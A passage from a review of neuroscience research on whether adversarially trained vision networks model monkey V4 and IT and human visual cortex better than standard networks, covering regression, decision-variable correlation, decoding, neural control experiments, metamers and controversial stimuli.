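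## Do robust networks predict V4 and inferior temporal cortex better?

Adversarial training of moderate strength improves ResNet50's predictions of V4 neurons, most of all for artificial images that contain no objects. Evidence of a gain in IT is much weaker. Canatar and colleagues found almost no change in prediction error in either area, and a test of how networks and monkeys tell categories apart showed no gain for the two areas together. Differences between the studies in the strength of the adversarial training, the layer, the images and the measure of similarity could account for much of the disagreement.

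### Natural and synthetic images in V4

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, compared 38 networks using recordings that Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo had made in V4 of three macaques. The monkeys saw two kinds of image. The natural set had 640 greyscale pictures, each showing a computer-generated object, such as a car, a face or a chair, at a random position, size and angle against an unrelated photograph. An optimisation program generated the synthetic set, using a model of V4 built on AlexNet to find pixel patterns that the model predicted would drive one recorded neuron strongly, sometimes while keeping the others quiet. These images contain curves and textures but no recognisable object.

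Ren and Bashivan used a regression like that of Kong and colleagues, with 25 partial least squares components, but fitted it only to natural images. For each neuron, they chose the layer, out of all of them, that best predicted its responses to held-out natural images. They then used the same layer and weights to predict its responses to the synthetic images. The synthetic score therefore measures whether a relationship between network and neuron that holds for pictures of objects also holds for very different images.

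Adversarial training often does not improve predictions of V4 and inferior temporal cortex. Across the networks, the typical correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.68 to 0.84 on natural images but 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones. With a standard ResNet50, 85% of neurons had a correlation above 0.6 on natural images, compared with 38% on synthetic ones.

Twelve of the 38 networks were adversarially trained ResNet50s. Nine came from Salman and colleagues, with l2 limits from 0.01 to 5, and three came from MadryLab. Most of the robust networks predicted V4 better than the standard ResNet50, and the five networks with the highest synthetic scores were all robust. Among the networks trained with l2 limits, predictivity rose with the limit up to an intermediate value and then fell, whereas Kong and colleagues found that the gain in V1 levelled off. Other differences in training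 are unlikely to explain the V4 curve, because Salman and colleagues varied only the limit across their nine networks.

Ren and Bashivan also compared, for each neuron, the predictions of the standard network and one adversarially trained with an l2 limit of 0.25. The adversarially trained network predicted almost every neuron better on natural images. On synthetic images, it predicted most neurons better, but the gains varied more and were especially large for some neurons.

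A network's accuracy under attack was a less reliable guide. Across the networks, it correlated with natural scores, mainly when the attacks were small, but not significantly with synthetic scores. This may be partly because, beyond the peak, stronger training makes a network harder to fool with large perturbations but worse at predicting V4.

The earlier example of networks C and D suggests why synthetic images could favour robust networks. C's first unit responds to an object's shape s, while D's responds to a faint texture t that goes with the shape. Suppose a V4 neuron fires 10 + 5s spikes, which is 15 for dogs and 5 for cars. A regression on either network reproduces these responses exactly for the four ordinary images. If the monkey then sees a synthetic image with a dog's shape (s = 1) and no texture (t = 0), the neuron fires 15 spikes, as the regression on C predicts, but the regression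 on D predicts 10.

Ren and Bashivan did not test this explanation, and the way the images were made complicates it. The program that made them relied on a standard AlexNet, so it may have filled them with fragile patterns that standard networks respond to and V4 neurons do not. The synthetic set would then be harder for standard networks than other unusual images would be.

MoCo, one of the label-free training methods that Canatar and colleagues tested, also raised the synthetic score for ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers. Outside convolutional networks, *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) reports a state-of-the-art V4 score on Brain-Score. That network also learned to tolerate rotated images, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

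### How decision variable correlation works

A regression score covers everything that makes a neuron's response vary, including an object's position and size. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) considered only the part of the response that separates categories. They tested whether a network and a monkey find the same images easy to categorise and the same ones ambiguous.

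Their measure extends signal detection theory, in which an observer reduces the evidence for one answer over another to a single number, the decision variable. The recorded monkeys only looked at the images and made no decisions. Qian and colleagues therefore calculated the decision variable that the best linear readout of the recorded neurons would produce, and did the same for networks. The images were 3,200 pictures of objects from eight categories, of the kind that Canatar and colleagues used for V4 and IT. For two observers, each of which can be a monkey or a network, the calculation has six steps:

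1. Reduce each observer's responses to 25 principal components. A network layer can have millions of units, and a pair of categories has only 800 images, so many directions in the full layer would separate the categories equally well and the choice among them would be arbitrary.
2. Choose two categories, such as cars and faces, and use linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates them. This method looks for a large gap between the categories relative to the spread within each.
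3. Find each image's position along that direction. This is its decision variable, and a value near the midpoint means that the image is hard to categorise.
4. Correlate the two observers' decision variables across the images of cars, and then across the images of faces.
5. Correct the correlations for noise.
6. Repeat this for all 28 pairs of categories and average the results.

Step 4 computes the correlation within one category because any two observers who can tell cars from faces would correlate strongly across both categories. Suppose positive values mean "car", and observer A gives four cars the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 while observer B gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both observers classify every car correctly, but their correlation is −1 because the cars that A finds easiest are the ones that B finds hardest.

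The noise correction splits each observer's neurons or units into two halves and calculates a decision variable from each half. If A₁ and A₂ are the two versions for observer A, B₁ and B₂ are those for observer B, and ρ is the correlation, then

DVC = r_cross / r_self

r_cross = [ρ(A₁,B₁) × ρ(A₁,B₂) × ρ(A₂,B₁) × ρ(A₂,B₂)]^(1/4)

r_self = [ρ(A₁,A₂) × ρ(B₁,B₂)]^(1/2)

The numerator is the typical agreement between the observers, and the denominator, r_self, measures how consistent each one is across its two halves. If all four correlations between a monkey and a network are 0.3, the monkey's halves correlate at 0.5 and the network's at 0.9, then r_self is 0.67 and the corrected value is 0.45.

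### Monkeys, standard networks and robust networks

Qian and colleagues used 100 neurons from each of two monkeys, combining V4 and IT. For each network they used the penultimate layer.

| Observers compared | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys, V4 and IT combined | 0.57 |
| The two monkeys, V4 only | 0.63 |
| The two monkeys, IT only | 0.41 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 ± 0.05 |
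| Nine robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| 13 networks trained on larger image collections, with the monkeys | 0.24 ± 0.05 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 ± 0.09 |

The robust networks matched the monkeys no better than the standard networks did. The difference of 0.02 is smaller than the spread among standard networks, so it is weak evidence that adversarial training makes the match worse. The agreement among robust networks is more striking, since it exceeds the agreement between two animals of the same species. It also held across different architectures, which fits the CKA evidence that robust ImageNet networks converge, although they do not converge on the monkeys' way of separating categories.

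As a baseline, Qian and colleagues applied the same calculation to the raw pixels and got correlations of 0.153 and 0.195 with the two monkeys. The pictures are simple enough that a linear readout of the pixels can partly separate the categories, so some of the agreement between networks and monkeys may reflect coarse outlines that any observer would pick up. Scores of 0.27 and 0.29 are only about a quarter of the way from the pixels' average score to the score between the two monkeys.

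The comparison has other weaknesses. The figure of 0.57 comes from a single pair of animals, and the robust networks were not each paired with a standard network of the same architecture. The robust set included two Swin transformers, a ConvNeXt and several ResNets, while the standard set ranged from AlexNet to recent transformers. Averaging over these networks could hide a gain within one architecture.

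Qian and colleagues found that, among standard networks, higher accuracy on ImageNet went with lower agreement with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). This trend held when they repeated some of the analysis with 10 or 50 principal components, with rank correlations, and with a different version of the discriminant analysis. They also found it in one of the three monkeys from Ren and Bashivan's V4 data, again using only standard networks. No one has yet applied the measure to robust networks on the recordings where regression showed a gain.

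### V4 and IT benchmarks across 144 networks

Hoak and colleagues offer a broader but less controlled comparison. They use 105 Brain-Score benchmarks of three kinds: neural recordings, human behaviour, and standard computer-vision tests such as accuracy on distorted images. Their V4 and IT benchmarks include regressions on four sets of recordings for each area. Of the neural benchmarks, these correlated most strongly with accuracy under weak attacks.

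The correlation with V4 and IT may partly reflect how well a network classifies images in general. At the smallest attack limit, 0.25/255, the average score on computer-vision tests explained 19.4% of the variation in accuracy under attack, about twice as much as the average neural score. A network that classifies clean images well has an advantage under a tiny perturbation, and its features may also help predict V4 and IT. When the limit rose to 1/255, the computer-vision scores explained only 2.3%. Behavioural scores explained 5.7% at the smallest limit and essentially nothing at the largest.

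Hoak and colleagues also mapped networks so that those with similar benchmark scores sat close together. The most robust networks formed one tight group, while fragile networks were scattered. They took this to suggest that particular kinds of similarity to biological vision produce robustness. However, the scores include ordinary accuracy and reliance on shape, so the robust networks could cluster because adversarial training makes them classify images in similar ways, whether or not they resemble V4 or IT.

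### Decoding images from human brain scans

The most favourable result for robust networks comes from a test in the opposite direction, which predicts a network's responses from brain activity. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) used functional MRI scans of people looking at photographs. CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions, and it represents each image as a list of 768 numbers. A linear decoder learned to predict that list from a person's brain activity. Bok and colleagues then guessed which picture the person had seen by choosing the test image whose list was closest to the prediction.

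The models were standard CLIP and versions made robust by adversarial fine-tuning, using FARE or TeCoA with l-infinity limits of 2/255 or 4/255. All were vision transformers of the same size. The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) has 982 test images, so chance accuracy is 0.1%. The Generic Object Decoding dataset (GOD) has 50, from categories the decoder never saw in training, so chance accuracy is 2%. The last column measures, without a decoder, how closely the similarities between images in the network match those in the brain.

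| Network | Correct image, NSD | Correct image, GOD | Similarity of patterns, NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 20% | 29% | 0.285 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 30% | 34% | 0.350 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 33% | 37% | 0.366 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 27% | 42% | 0.386 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 30% | 52% | 0.425 |

These decoders learned to match each brain response to the correct image rather than to other images. Ridge regression gave much lower accuracy, but on the NSD images every robust version still beat standard CLIP, with 7% to 10% correct compared with 4%. On the GOD images, one robust version (FARE at 4/255) did slightly worse than standard CLIP.

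The further training alone might have improved the match, and Bok and colleagues didn't test a version given the same training without perturbations. This is a serious gap for TeCoA, which trains on class labels. It matters less for FARE, which trains the network to keep its response to a perturbed image close to the original CLIP's response to the clean one. Without perturbations, the original network would already meet that objective perfectly, so training would change nothing. The FARE gains therefore come from training on perturbations.

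This result doesn't show that robust networks match V4 or IT better, because Bok and colleagues pooled responses from across the visual cortex. The result also comes from transformers trained on captions, whose final representations may differ greatly from those of a ResNet50 trained on labels.

The direction of prediction could also explain why decoding improved but Canatar and colleagues' error in predicting IT did not. Suppose a brain area represents only an object's shape, while a network represents the shape and an unrelated texture, with equal variance. A regression from the network to the brain predicts perfectly, because it can give the texture zero weight. A regression from the brain to the network can explain only half of the network's variance, and the CKA between the two is 0.71. If adversarial training removes the texture, the network-to-brain score stays the same, while the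 brain-to-network score and CKA rise to their maximum.

Experiments on monkeys confirm that how well a network predicts IT can differ from how well IT predicts the network. Muzellec and Kar found that networks that explain about 50% of the variance in IT often have units that IT activity cannot predict. Predictions between monkeys work equally well in both directions, so the mismatch is not just an effect of noisy recordings. Kostousov and colleagues steered a network's eigenspectrum without adversarial training and examined the fifth of units that IT predicted best. In the networks with the steepest spectra, IT explained 45% of the variance in these units. The units explained only 37% of the variance in IT, less than in networks with shallower spectra, so making a network easier to predict from the brain doesn't necessarily make it predict the brain better.

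### Sources of the disagreement

The table compares the designs of the four studies that tested robust networks directly.

| | Ren and Bashivan | Canatar and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Bok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain area | V4 | V4 and IT, separately | V4 and IT, together | Human visual cortex |
| Robust networks | ResNet50, l2 limits from 0.01 to 5, and l-infinity | ResNet50, l2 limit of 3 and l-infinity limit of 4/255 | Mixed designs | CLIP transformers |
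| Layer | Best for each neuron | Sixteen stages | Penultimate | Final image representation |
| Measure | Network predicts neurons | Network predicts neurons | Agreement on categories | Brain predicts network |
| Effect of adversarial training | Gain, with a peak | Little change in error | No gain | Gain |

The strength of adversarial training probably matters most for V4. Canatar and colleagues used only strongly trained networks, and Qian and colleagues seem to have done the same. The two robust ResNet50s on Qian and colleagues' list have clean accuracies of 64.02% and 62.56%, close to those of the networks that Salman and colleagues and MadryLab trained with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. That limit allows perturbations with a larger l2 norm than any of the l2 limits Ren and Bashivan tested. Both comparisons may therefore have left out the limits at which V4 prediction improves most.

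Very strong adversarial training may also make networks less sensitive to perturbations than the brain is. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) reports that units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive to adversarial perturbations than recording sites in IT. A network less sensitive than IT could lose some of the features that IT neurons use.

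The loss of clean accuracy is harder to separate from training strength, because accuracy falls as the perturbation limit rises in Salman and colleagues' networks. Strongly trained networks may resist perturbations by discarding features that V4 neurons also use, which would produce the falling part of the curve. But lower accuracy doesn't explain the decision variable correlations. The robust networks on Qian and colleagues' list range from 53% to 79% in clean accuracy, yet their scores varied by only about 0.02. Among the standard networks, the less accurate ones tended to agree better with the monkeys. The robust networks average about 70% accuracy, compared with 76% for the standard ones, so from accuracy alone we would expect them to agree slightly better with the monkeys, but they agreed slightly worse.

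The choice of layer could hide a real gain in V4. Ren and Bashivan picked the best layer for each neuron, and most V4 neurons matched two or three layers well. Qian and colleagues used the penultimate layer, where standard training removes variation within each class and a ResNet has averaged over all positions in the image. If adversarial training mainly improves the early and middle layers, as its effects on V1 suggest, a test of the penultimate layer would miss the improvement. The choice of layer can't explain the IT results of Canatar and colleagues, though, because they tested stages throughout ResNet50.

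The two measures also depend on different things. In the pictures used for these tests, objects vary in position, size and angle, and V4 neurons respond to all three. A network that represents them more as V4 does scores higher in a regression, but its decision variable correlation rises only if its ranking of which cars look most like faces also becomes more like the monkey's. The regression can also choose new weights for every neuron, whereas the measure of Qian and colleagues does not fit the network to the brain and sets one direction per pair of categories from each observer's own responses. A network can therefore contain all the features needed to predict a neuron and still weight them differently from a monkey when it separates categories. Similarly, Ren and Bashivan found that when regressions on different layers or networks predicted a neuron almost equally well, they often made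 quite different predictions for individual images.

The choice of images explains why the largest gains appeared in only one study. Ren and Bashivan's natural images come from the same eight categories as the pictures in the other monkey studies, and networks already predict responses to them well, which leaves little room for improvement. Networks predict responses to synthetic images poorly. Features that normally occur together can appear separately in these images, so networks that relied on the wrong feature lose accuracy. Neither Canatar and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues tested robust networks on synthetic images in V4 or IT.

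### Findings that hold across methods

In all three monkey studies, the robust networks were far from perfect models of V4 and IT on natural images, and strong adversarial training did not improve the match much. Greater robustness didn't reliably make it closer. V4 predictivity peaked and then fell as training grew stronger, and the correlation between robustness and neural scores across 144 networks weakened as the attacks grew stronger. The decoding results are a partial exception, since the stronger limit usually did better, but Bok and colleagues tested only two limits.

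Robust networks also resemble one another on ImageNet, as shown by CKA, decision variable correlation and the map of benchmark scores. Comparisons with brain recordings do not show them also converging towards V4 or IT.

The V4 gain from weaker adversarial training is plausible, but the evidence comes from one study of one architecture, with recordings from three animals. No comparable study has used regression to predict IT responses from networks trained with a range of perturbation limits. Applying decision variable correlation to Salman and colleagues' nine ResNet50s, layer by layer, on the same V4 recordings would show whether the gain extends to how the neurons separate categories or is limited to other image features.

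## Do robust networks react to designed image changes as brains and people do?

Robust and standard networks predict V4 and IT responses to ordinary pictures about equally well, but images designed with a robust ResNet50 change the firing of monkey IT neurons far more predictably than images designed with a standard one. However, IT neurons are more sensitive to tiny perturbations than strongly trained robust networks are, and robust networks often classify designed images differently from people.

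### Why models with equal scores can differ

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* that surveys have found hundreds of networks whose correlations with responses in high-level visual cortex differ by no more than 0.1.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how such models can still differ. An encoding model predicts a neuron's response as the sum w·x, where x lists the network's features and w their regression weights. To drive the neuron, an experimenter changes the image so that the features move in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, which is w itself. Some features, particularly those for fine detail, hardly vary across natural images. Giving such a feature the wrong weight barely affects the model's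 predictions for natural images, but the wrong weight has its full effect when the experimenter moves the features along w.

Suppose a neuron's response equals one feature, x₁, which has a variance of 1 across photographs. A second feature, x₂, responds to fine detail and has a variance of 0.0001. Two encoding models, G and H, both give x₁ the correct weight of 1 but give x₂ different weights.

| Model | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Variance explained on photographs | Predicted change after a step of length 1 along w | Actual change in the neuron |
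|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 and 0.1 | more than 99.99% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H | 1 and 5 | 99.75% | 5.10 | 0.20 |

No realistic recording could distinguish the two models on photographs. G accurately predicts the effect of images designed to drive the neuron, while H overestimates it by a factor of 26.

Wang and colleagues set out to explain why some models that can't design images that drive neurons can still predict which of another model's images will. The example also accounts for this finding. A step designed with G changes mostly x₁. H predicts a rise of 1.49 for that step, which is too large, but it would still rank a series of such steps correctly.

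The models that fail at control tend to produce changes in fine detail. Adversarial training reduces a network's preference for fine stripes, so it could plausibly help. The theory is simplified, though, because it assumes the experimenter can change features directly. A real experimenter can change only pixels, and the network determines which feature changes need only small pixel changes.

### Perturbing models of the human visual cortex

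In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) looked for the image changes that most affect encoding models of the human brain. They used functional MRI scans of four people who each saw the same 1,000 photographs three times. The scans measure activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They chose the fusiform face area, the extrastriate body area and the parahippocampal place area, which respond most to faces, bodies and scenes respectively.

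They built encoding models from 14 standard networks of varied design and from ResNet50 networks trained with l2 limits between 0.1 and 5 or l-infinity limits between 0.5/255 and 8/255. They used 485 photographs to choose a layer and fit a ridge regression, then tested the model on the other 515. With each model frozen, they searched for the perturbation that most changed a voxel's predicted response, limiting its l2 size to 5. If spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about three brightness steps out of 255. In a pilot experiment, people could not detect noise of this size.

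The standard models were highly sensitive, even to perturbations of size 1. In one case, a barely visible change to a photograph of a face moved the predicted response of the face area far outside its usual range, while shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. The robust models were much less sensitive. Perturbations with an l-infinity limit gave nearly the same results, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of sensitivities.

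Sensitivity also separates models better than accuracy does. McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) reported an earlier analysis of the same kind in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*. After dividing each measure by its largest value, they found a variance across models of 0.025 for sensitivity and 0.002 for accuracy. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the brain data in their analysis, but the later paper describes robust and standard models as similarly accurate, so any loss is probably small. Regressions that used only a few of a network's features made the models harder to perturb and did not lower their accuracy. Some of the fragility therefore comes from the regression weights, as one would expect from the theory of Wang and colleagues.

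### Perturbation subspaces

McNeal and Ratan Murty then tested whether different models are sensitive to the same changes. They used a single gradient step of size 5 to perturb one model's average predicted response across 50 voxels, then showed the perturbed images to every other model. Perturbations from standard models barely affected other models, while those from robust models had a larger effect, though still much smaller than their effect on the model they came from.

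A single step finds only one sensitive direction, and a model may have many. The fuller method uses the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input:

1. Choose an image and 50 voxels with reliable signals and good predictions.
2. Compute the Jacobian J, which has 50 rows and 150,528 columns. Each entry is the rate at which one voxel's predicted response changes with one pixel value. For a small perturbation δ, the predicted responses change by Jδ.
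3. Use singular value decomposition to find 50 perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered by how strongly they change the 50 responses together. These directions span the perturbation subspace. A small change perpendicular to all of them leaves every prediction almost unchanged.
4. Compare two models' subspaces by the cosine between their strongest directions, by the share of one model's strongest direction that lies inside the other's subspace, and by the average cosine of the angles between the whole subspaces. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

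Comparing Jacobians distinguishes networks C and D from the earlier example, although regressions on the two gave identical predictions for all four photographs. The Jacobian of C's model points entirely along the object's shape s, and that of D's model entirely along the faint texture t, so their subspaces have zero overlap.

For pairs of standard models, all three measures were low. The subspaces of robust models overlapped more with one another, but only modestly with those of standard models. A random direction has on average only 0.03% of its squared length inside a given 50-dimensional subspace, so the greater overlap among robust models is unlikely to be due to chance. Robustness may not be its only cause, though, because the robust models were all ResNet50s, while the standard ones included transformers and many kinds of convolutional network. Comparing several standard ResNet50s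 would show how much of the overlap comes from sharing an architecture.

In the last test, McNeal and Ratan Murty enlarged each perturbation until it had a fixed predicted effect. The robust models needed much larger perturbations, which transferred well to other models, especially robust ones. The changes were also meaningful to a person. Perturbations for the face area made images look either more or less like faces, those for the body area emphasised or removed body parts, and those meant to raise the place area's response turned people into background. Perturbations from standard models had the same predicted effect without visibly changing the image. Noise of the same size transferred less well, so the size of the robust perturbations doesn't fully explain their transfer.

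No one scanned a person looking at these images, so the case that robust models share the brain's sensitive directions rests on the models agreeing with each other and the changes looking sensible. The face area would probably respond more to an image that looks more like a face, but that prediction is weak because it also follows from most theories of the face area. The argument also depends on the brain hardly responding to changes that people can't see, which recordings from monkeys call into question.

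### Sensitivity averaged over many images

The Jacobian method above describes a model's sensitivity around one image at a time. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, average it over a set of images:

G = average over images of JᵀJ

For a small change η, ηᵀGη is the average squared change in the network's responses. In the coordinates shape, background and texture (s, b, t), the matrix G has diagonal entries 9, 1 and 0 for network C, and 0, 1 and 90,000 for network D. Subtracting D's matrix from C's leaves diagonal entries 9, 0 and −90,000. The most positive direction is shape, which changes C's responses more, and the most negative is texture, which changes D's more. CKA rates C and D as identical.

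Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani applied this subtraction to groups of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR10. Some had standard training, and others had ordinary adversarial training, TRADES or MART, which gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. They considered only smooth image deformations from a 32-dimensional set. They turned the directions that best separated two groups into visible deformations, then measured how differently the groups responded, using new images and new networks.

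| Groups compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Standard and ordinary adversarial training | 0.99 |
| Standard and TRADES | 1.22 |
| Standard and MART | 1.14 |
| Ordinary adversarial training and TRADES | 0.28 |

For scale, deformations derived from shuffled group labels gave a separation of 0.03 in a similar test that compared architectures. Ordinary adversarial training and MART hardly differed. Adversarial training therefore changes the response to smooth deformations, which it never explicitly penalises, and different forms of it do so in broadly similar ways.

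The same paper applies the method to recordings of mouse visual cortex responding to striped patterns that varied in orientation, width and position. A version that accounts for neural noise identified which of six areas a recording came from 45.8% of the time, compared with 28.8% for CKA and 16.7% for guessing. But Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani did not compare robust networks with the mouse cortex, so their results don't show whether adversarial training brings a network's sensitive directions closer to the brain's.

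### How sensitive IT neurons are

Attacking a neuron is harder than attacking a network, because no one can compute a neuron's gradient. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) got around this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* by building a model of the neurons and improving it every day:

1. Start with a ResNet50 trained with an l2 limit of 2, and add a linear readout that predicts 21 recording sites in a monkey's IT.
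2. For each site, compute the perturbations that the model predicts will raise or lower the response most.
3. Show the monkey the original and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each, and count spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each image appears.
4. Retrain the whole model on these responses, and repeat over six days.

The measured effect of perturbations with an l2 size of 1 grew by a factor of 2.7 between the second day and the sixth. Random noise of the same size, or a small step towards another photograph, had much less effect, so earlier experiments that relied on such changes would have underestimated how sensitive the neurons are.

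Guo and colleagues compared neurons with network units by dividing the average change in each one's response by the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary images. In the layer before the class scores of a standard ResNet50, perturbations changed unit responses by more than ten standard deviations on average. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than those units. Two robust networks had units slightly less sensitive than the IT sites, and both were trained with an l2 limit of 3. The true difference between the neurons and the robust units is probably larger than measured, because the researchers attacked the networks with exact gradients and 100 random restarts but had only an approximate model of the neurons.

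All the recorded sites responded to perturbations that people barely notice. A perturbation of size 1 is smaller than changing one pixel from black to white, which has a size of 1.73. Larger perturbations overrode a site's preference for particular kinds of object. With an average perturbation of size 4.0, a site responded as strongly to an image from a non-preferred category as to its preferred images. At size 10, images from non-preferred categories produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the preferred categories, though they usually still didn't look like those categories.

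These results weaken the argument that a network must be a poor model of the brain if imperceptible image changes alter its predictions, although standard networks are still far too sensitive to such changes.

The results don't show that human or monkey vision is as easy to fool as a network. The perturbations targeted one site at a time, and the brain recognises objects from the activity of millions of neurons. If a perturbation strongly affects only a few sites, the brain could still identify the object from the rest. The recordings also cover only 21 sites, each combining the spikes of several neurons.

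### Controlling single neurons in IT

Guo and colleagues used a robust network as a tool, and Prince and colleagues tested whether robustness makes a network a better one. They recorded from face-responsive regions of IT in two macaques and fitted encoding models to the responses to 800 natural images, using a standard ResNet50 and a robust one. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new natural images almost equally well, which agrees with the small difference in IT prediction error that Canatar and colleagues found.

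They then used feature accentuation, a technique that edits a photograph to strengthen or weaken whatever drives a model's prediction. For each of the five most reliable sites, they took ten photographs and made eleven versions of each, with predicted responses rising in steps from well below to well above the response predicted for the original. The monkey saw the images the next day. The table gives the average correlation between the intended and measured responses.

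| | Images from the robust ResNet50 | Images from the standard ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The robust network's edits emphasised connected face contours, while the standard network's edits altered local texture such as hair and fur.

In a second test, Prince and colleagues designed images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. This test is stricter than the first because both models predicted responses to the same images.

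The differences are large and appear in both monkeys, but there were only five sites in each and one network of each type. Faces may also favour a network that responds to contours. A correlation does not measure the size of the effect, so a neuron whose response rose by a tenth of the predicted amount at every step would still give a correlation of 1.

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, extends this work to five macaques, neurons in V3, V4 and IT, and ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers. Most networks again predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but their edited images differed greatly. Images from the robust ResNet and the robust transformer consistently changed firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 for some channels. The advantage is therefore not confined to face regions or to convolutional networks.

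### Controlling groups of neurons

It is harder to raise the responses of some neurons without changing those of their neighbours. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt in three macaques, using a ResNet50 trained with an l2 limit of 2. The researchers fitted the model to about ten IT sites using responses to at least 10,000 photographs, designed perturbations overnight and tested them the next day.

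They rescaled the responses so that every site had a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary images, written σ, and the sites were uncorrelated. If Δ is the list of changes in the n sites' responses and û is a list of length 1 that describes the intended pattern, then

intended effect = Δ·û

side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ·û)û‖ / √(n − 1)

For example, suppose the aim is to raise one site out of ten. If that site rises by 3σ and the other nine each rise by 1σ, the intended effect is 3σ and the side effect is 1σ.

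Across four experiments with arbitrary target patterns, the intended effect was typically 2.7σ, about 2.5 times the side effect. When Gaziv and colleagues averaged the changes over many images before computing the side effect, the ratio rose to 4.9, because the side effects differed between images and partly cancelled. Some single sites responded well beyond their normal range. One fired between 54 and 294 spikes per second for ordinary images and averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. The method also worked when the sequence of images mimicked what a person sees while looking around a scene.

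The model mostly predicted correctly which patterns would be easier to produce, but it overestimated the size of the effects. Errors in the fitted readout could cause such an overestimate even if the robust ResNet50 were a good model of IT. In a simulation, Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with units from the network itself, so only the fitted readout could be wrong. The ratio of intended effect to side effect still fell to a fifth of its predicted value.

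All these experiments used the robust network, so they show that it is good enough to control IT but not that a standard network would fail. The evidence for that failure comes from the direct comparison by Prince and colleagues.

The perturbations changed IT activity substantially, although the researchers could barely see them. A perturbation can therefore control IT neurons without looking meaningful, which complicates the use of meaningful image changes as evidence that a model is like the brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty relied partly on such evidence when they favoured robust models.

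### Metamers

Networks can also fail by ignoring differences that people notice, and adversarial training does not directly penalise this. Metamers reveal such failures. A model metamer of a photograph is a different image that produces nearly the same responses in a chosen stage of a network. Nanda and colleagues used similar images to compare pairs of networks, and metamer experiments replace the second network with a person. If people can't recognise the object in the metamer, the network ignores something that people rely on.

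In the earlier example, a metamer of an indoor dog for network D must have the dog's faint texture and the indoor background, but it can have any shape. If it had a car's shape, a person would see a car. A metamer for network C must have the dog's shape, so a person would still see a dog, perhaps with an odd texture. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on the texture, so it should make metamers easier to recognise.

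Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that people recognised metamers of robust networks more easily than metamers of standard networks, but that robust networks still ignored some differences that matter to people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) reported in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that people's ability to recognise a network's metamers closely tracked other networks' ability to recognise them. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network.

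### Images that divide robust networks

Controversial stimuli are images designed to make models disagree, so that people's answers show which model is closer to human vision. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced them in 2020, using small images of digits and CIFAR10 objects. When a robust and a standard network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. When two robust networks disagreed, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image.

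Reznik and colleagues extended the test to ImageNet and kept the images recognisable by using BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet categories. They chose four strong robust networks, all trained with an l-infinity limit of 4/255: the convolutional networks ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L. For each image, an evolutionary search adjusted BigGAN's inputs until two of the networks confidently assigned different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for images from a set of 1,008, with ten people judging each image.

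Each network matched people's choices on the images designed around it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of other people matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better when all ten people agreed or when people said they were certain.

The four networks' scores average about 50% by design, because the two networks being compared always disagree and a person must pick one of their answers. No network did better than the others, which is informative because a network whose category judgments matched those of the average person would have scored about 86%, lowering the other networks' scores. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with simulated observers.

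Networks give a fairer measure of agreement with people when they weren't used to design the images. Each of the four networks agreed with people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time on images designed around the other three. Another 17 robust networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The robust networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more often than they agreed with people. This need not conflict with the high similarity between robust ImageNet networks on CKA and decision variable correlation, because those measures used ordinary images, whereas two robust networks already disagreed about every image here.

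Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree significantly more with people. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because with so few networks a correlation must be at least about 0.5 to be significant, and all of the networks were fairly robust. Reznik and colleagues tested no standard networks, so their results don't show whether adversarial training increases or reduces agreement with people. Earlier experiments by Golan and colleagues suggest that it increases agreement.

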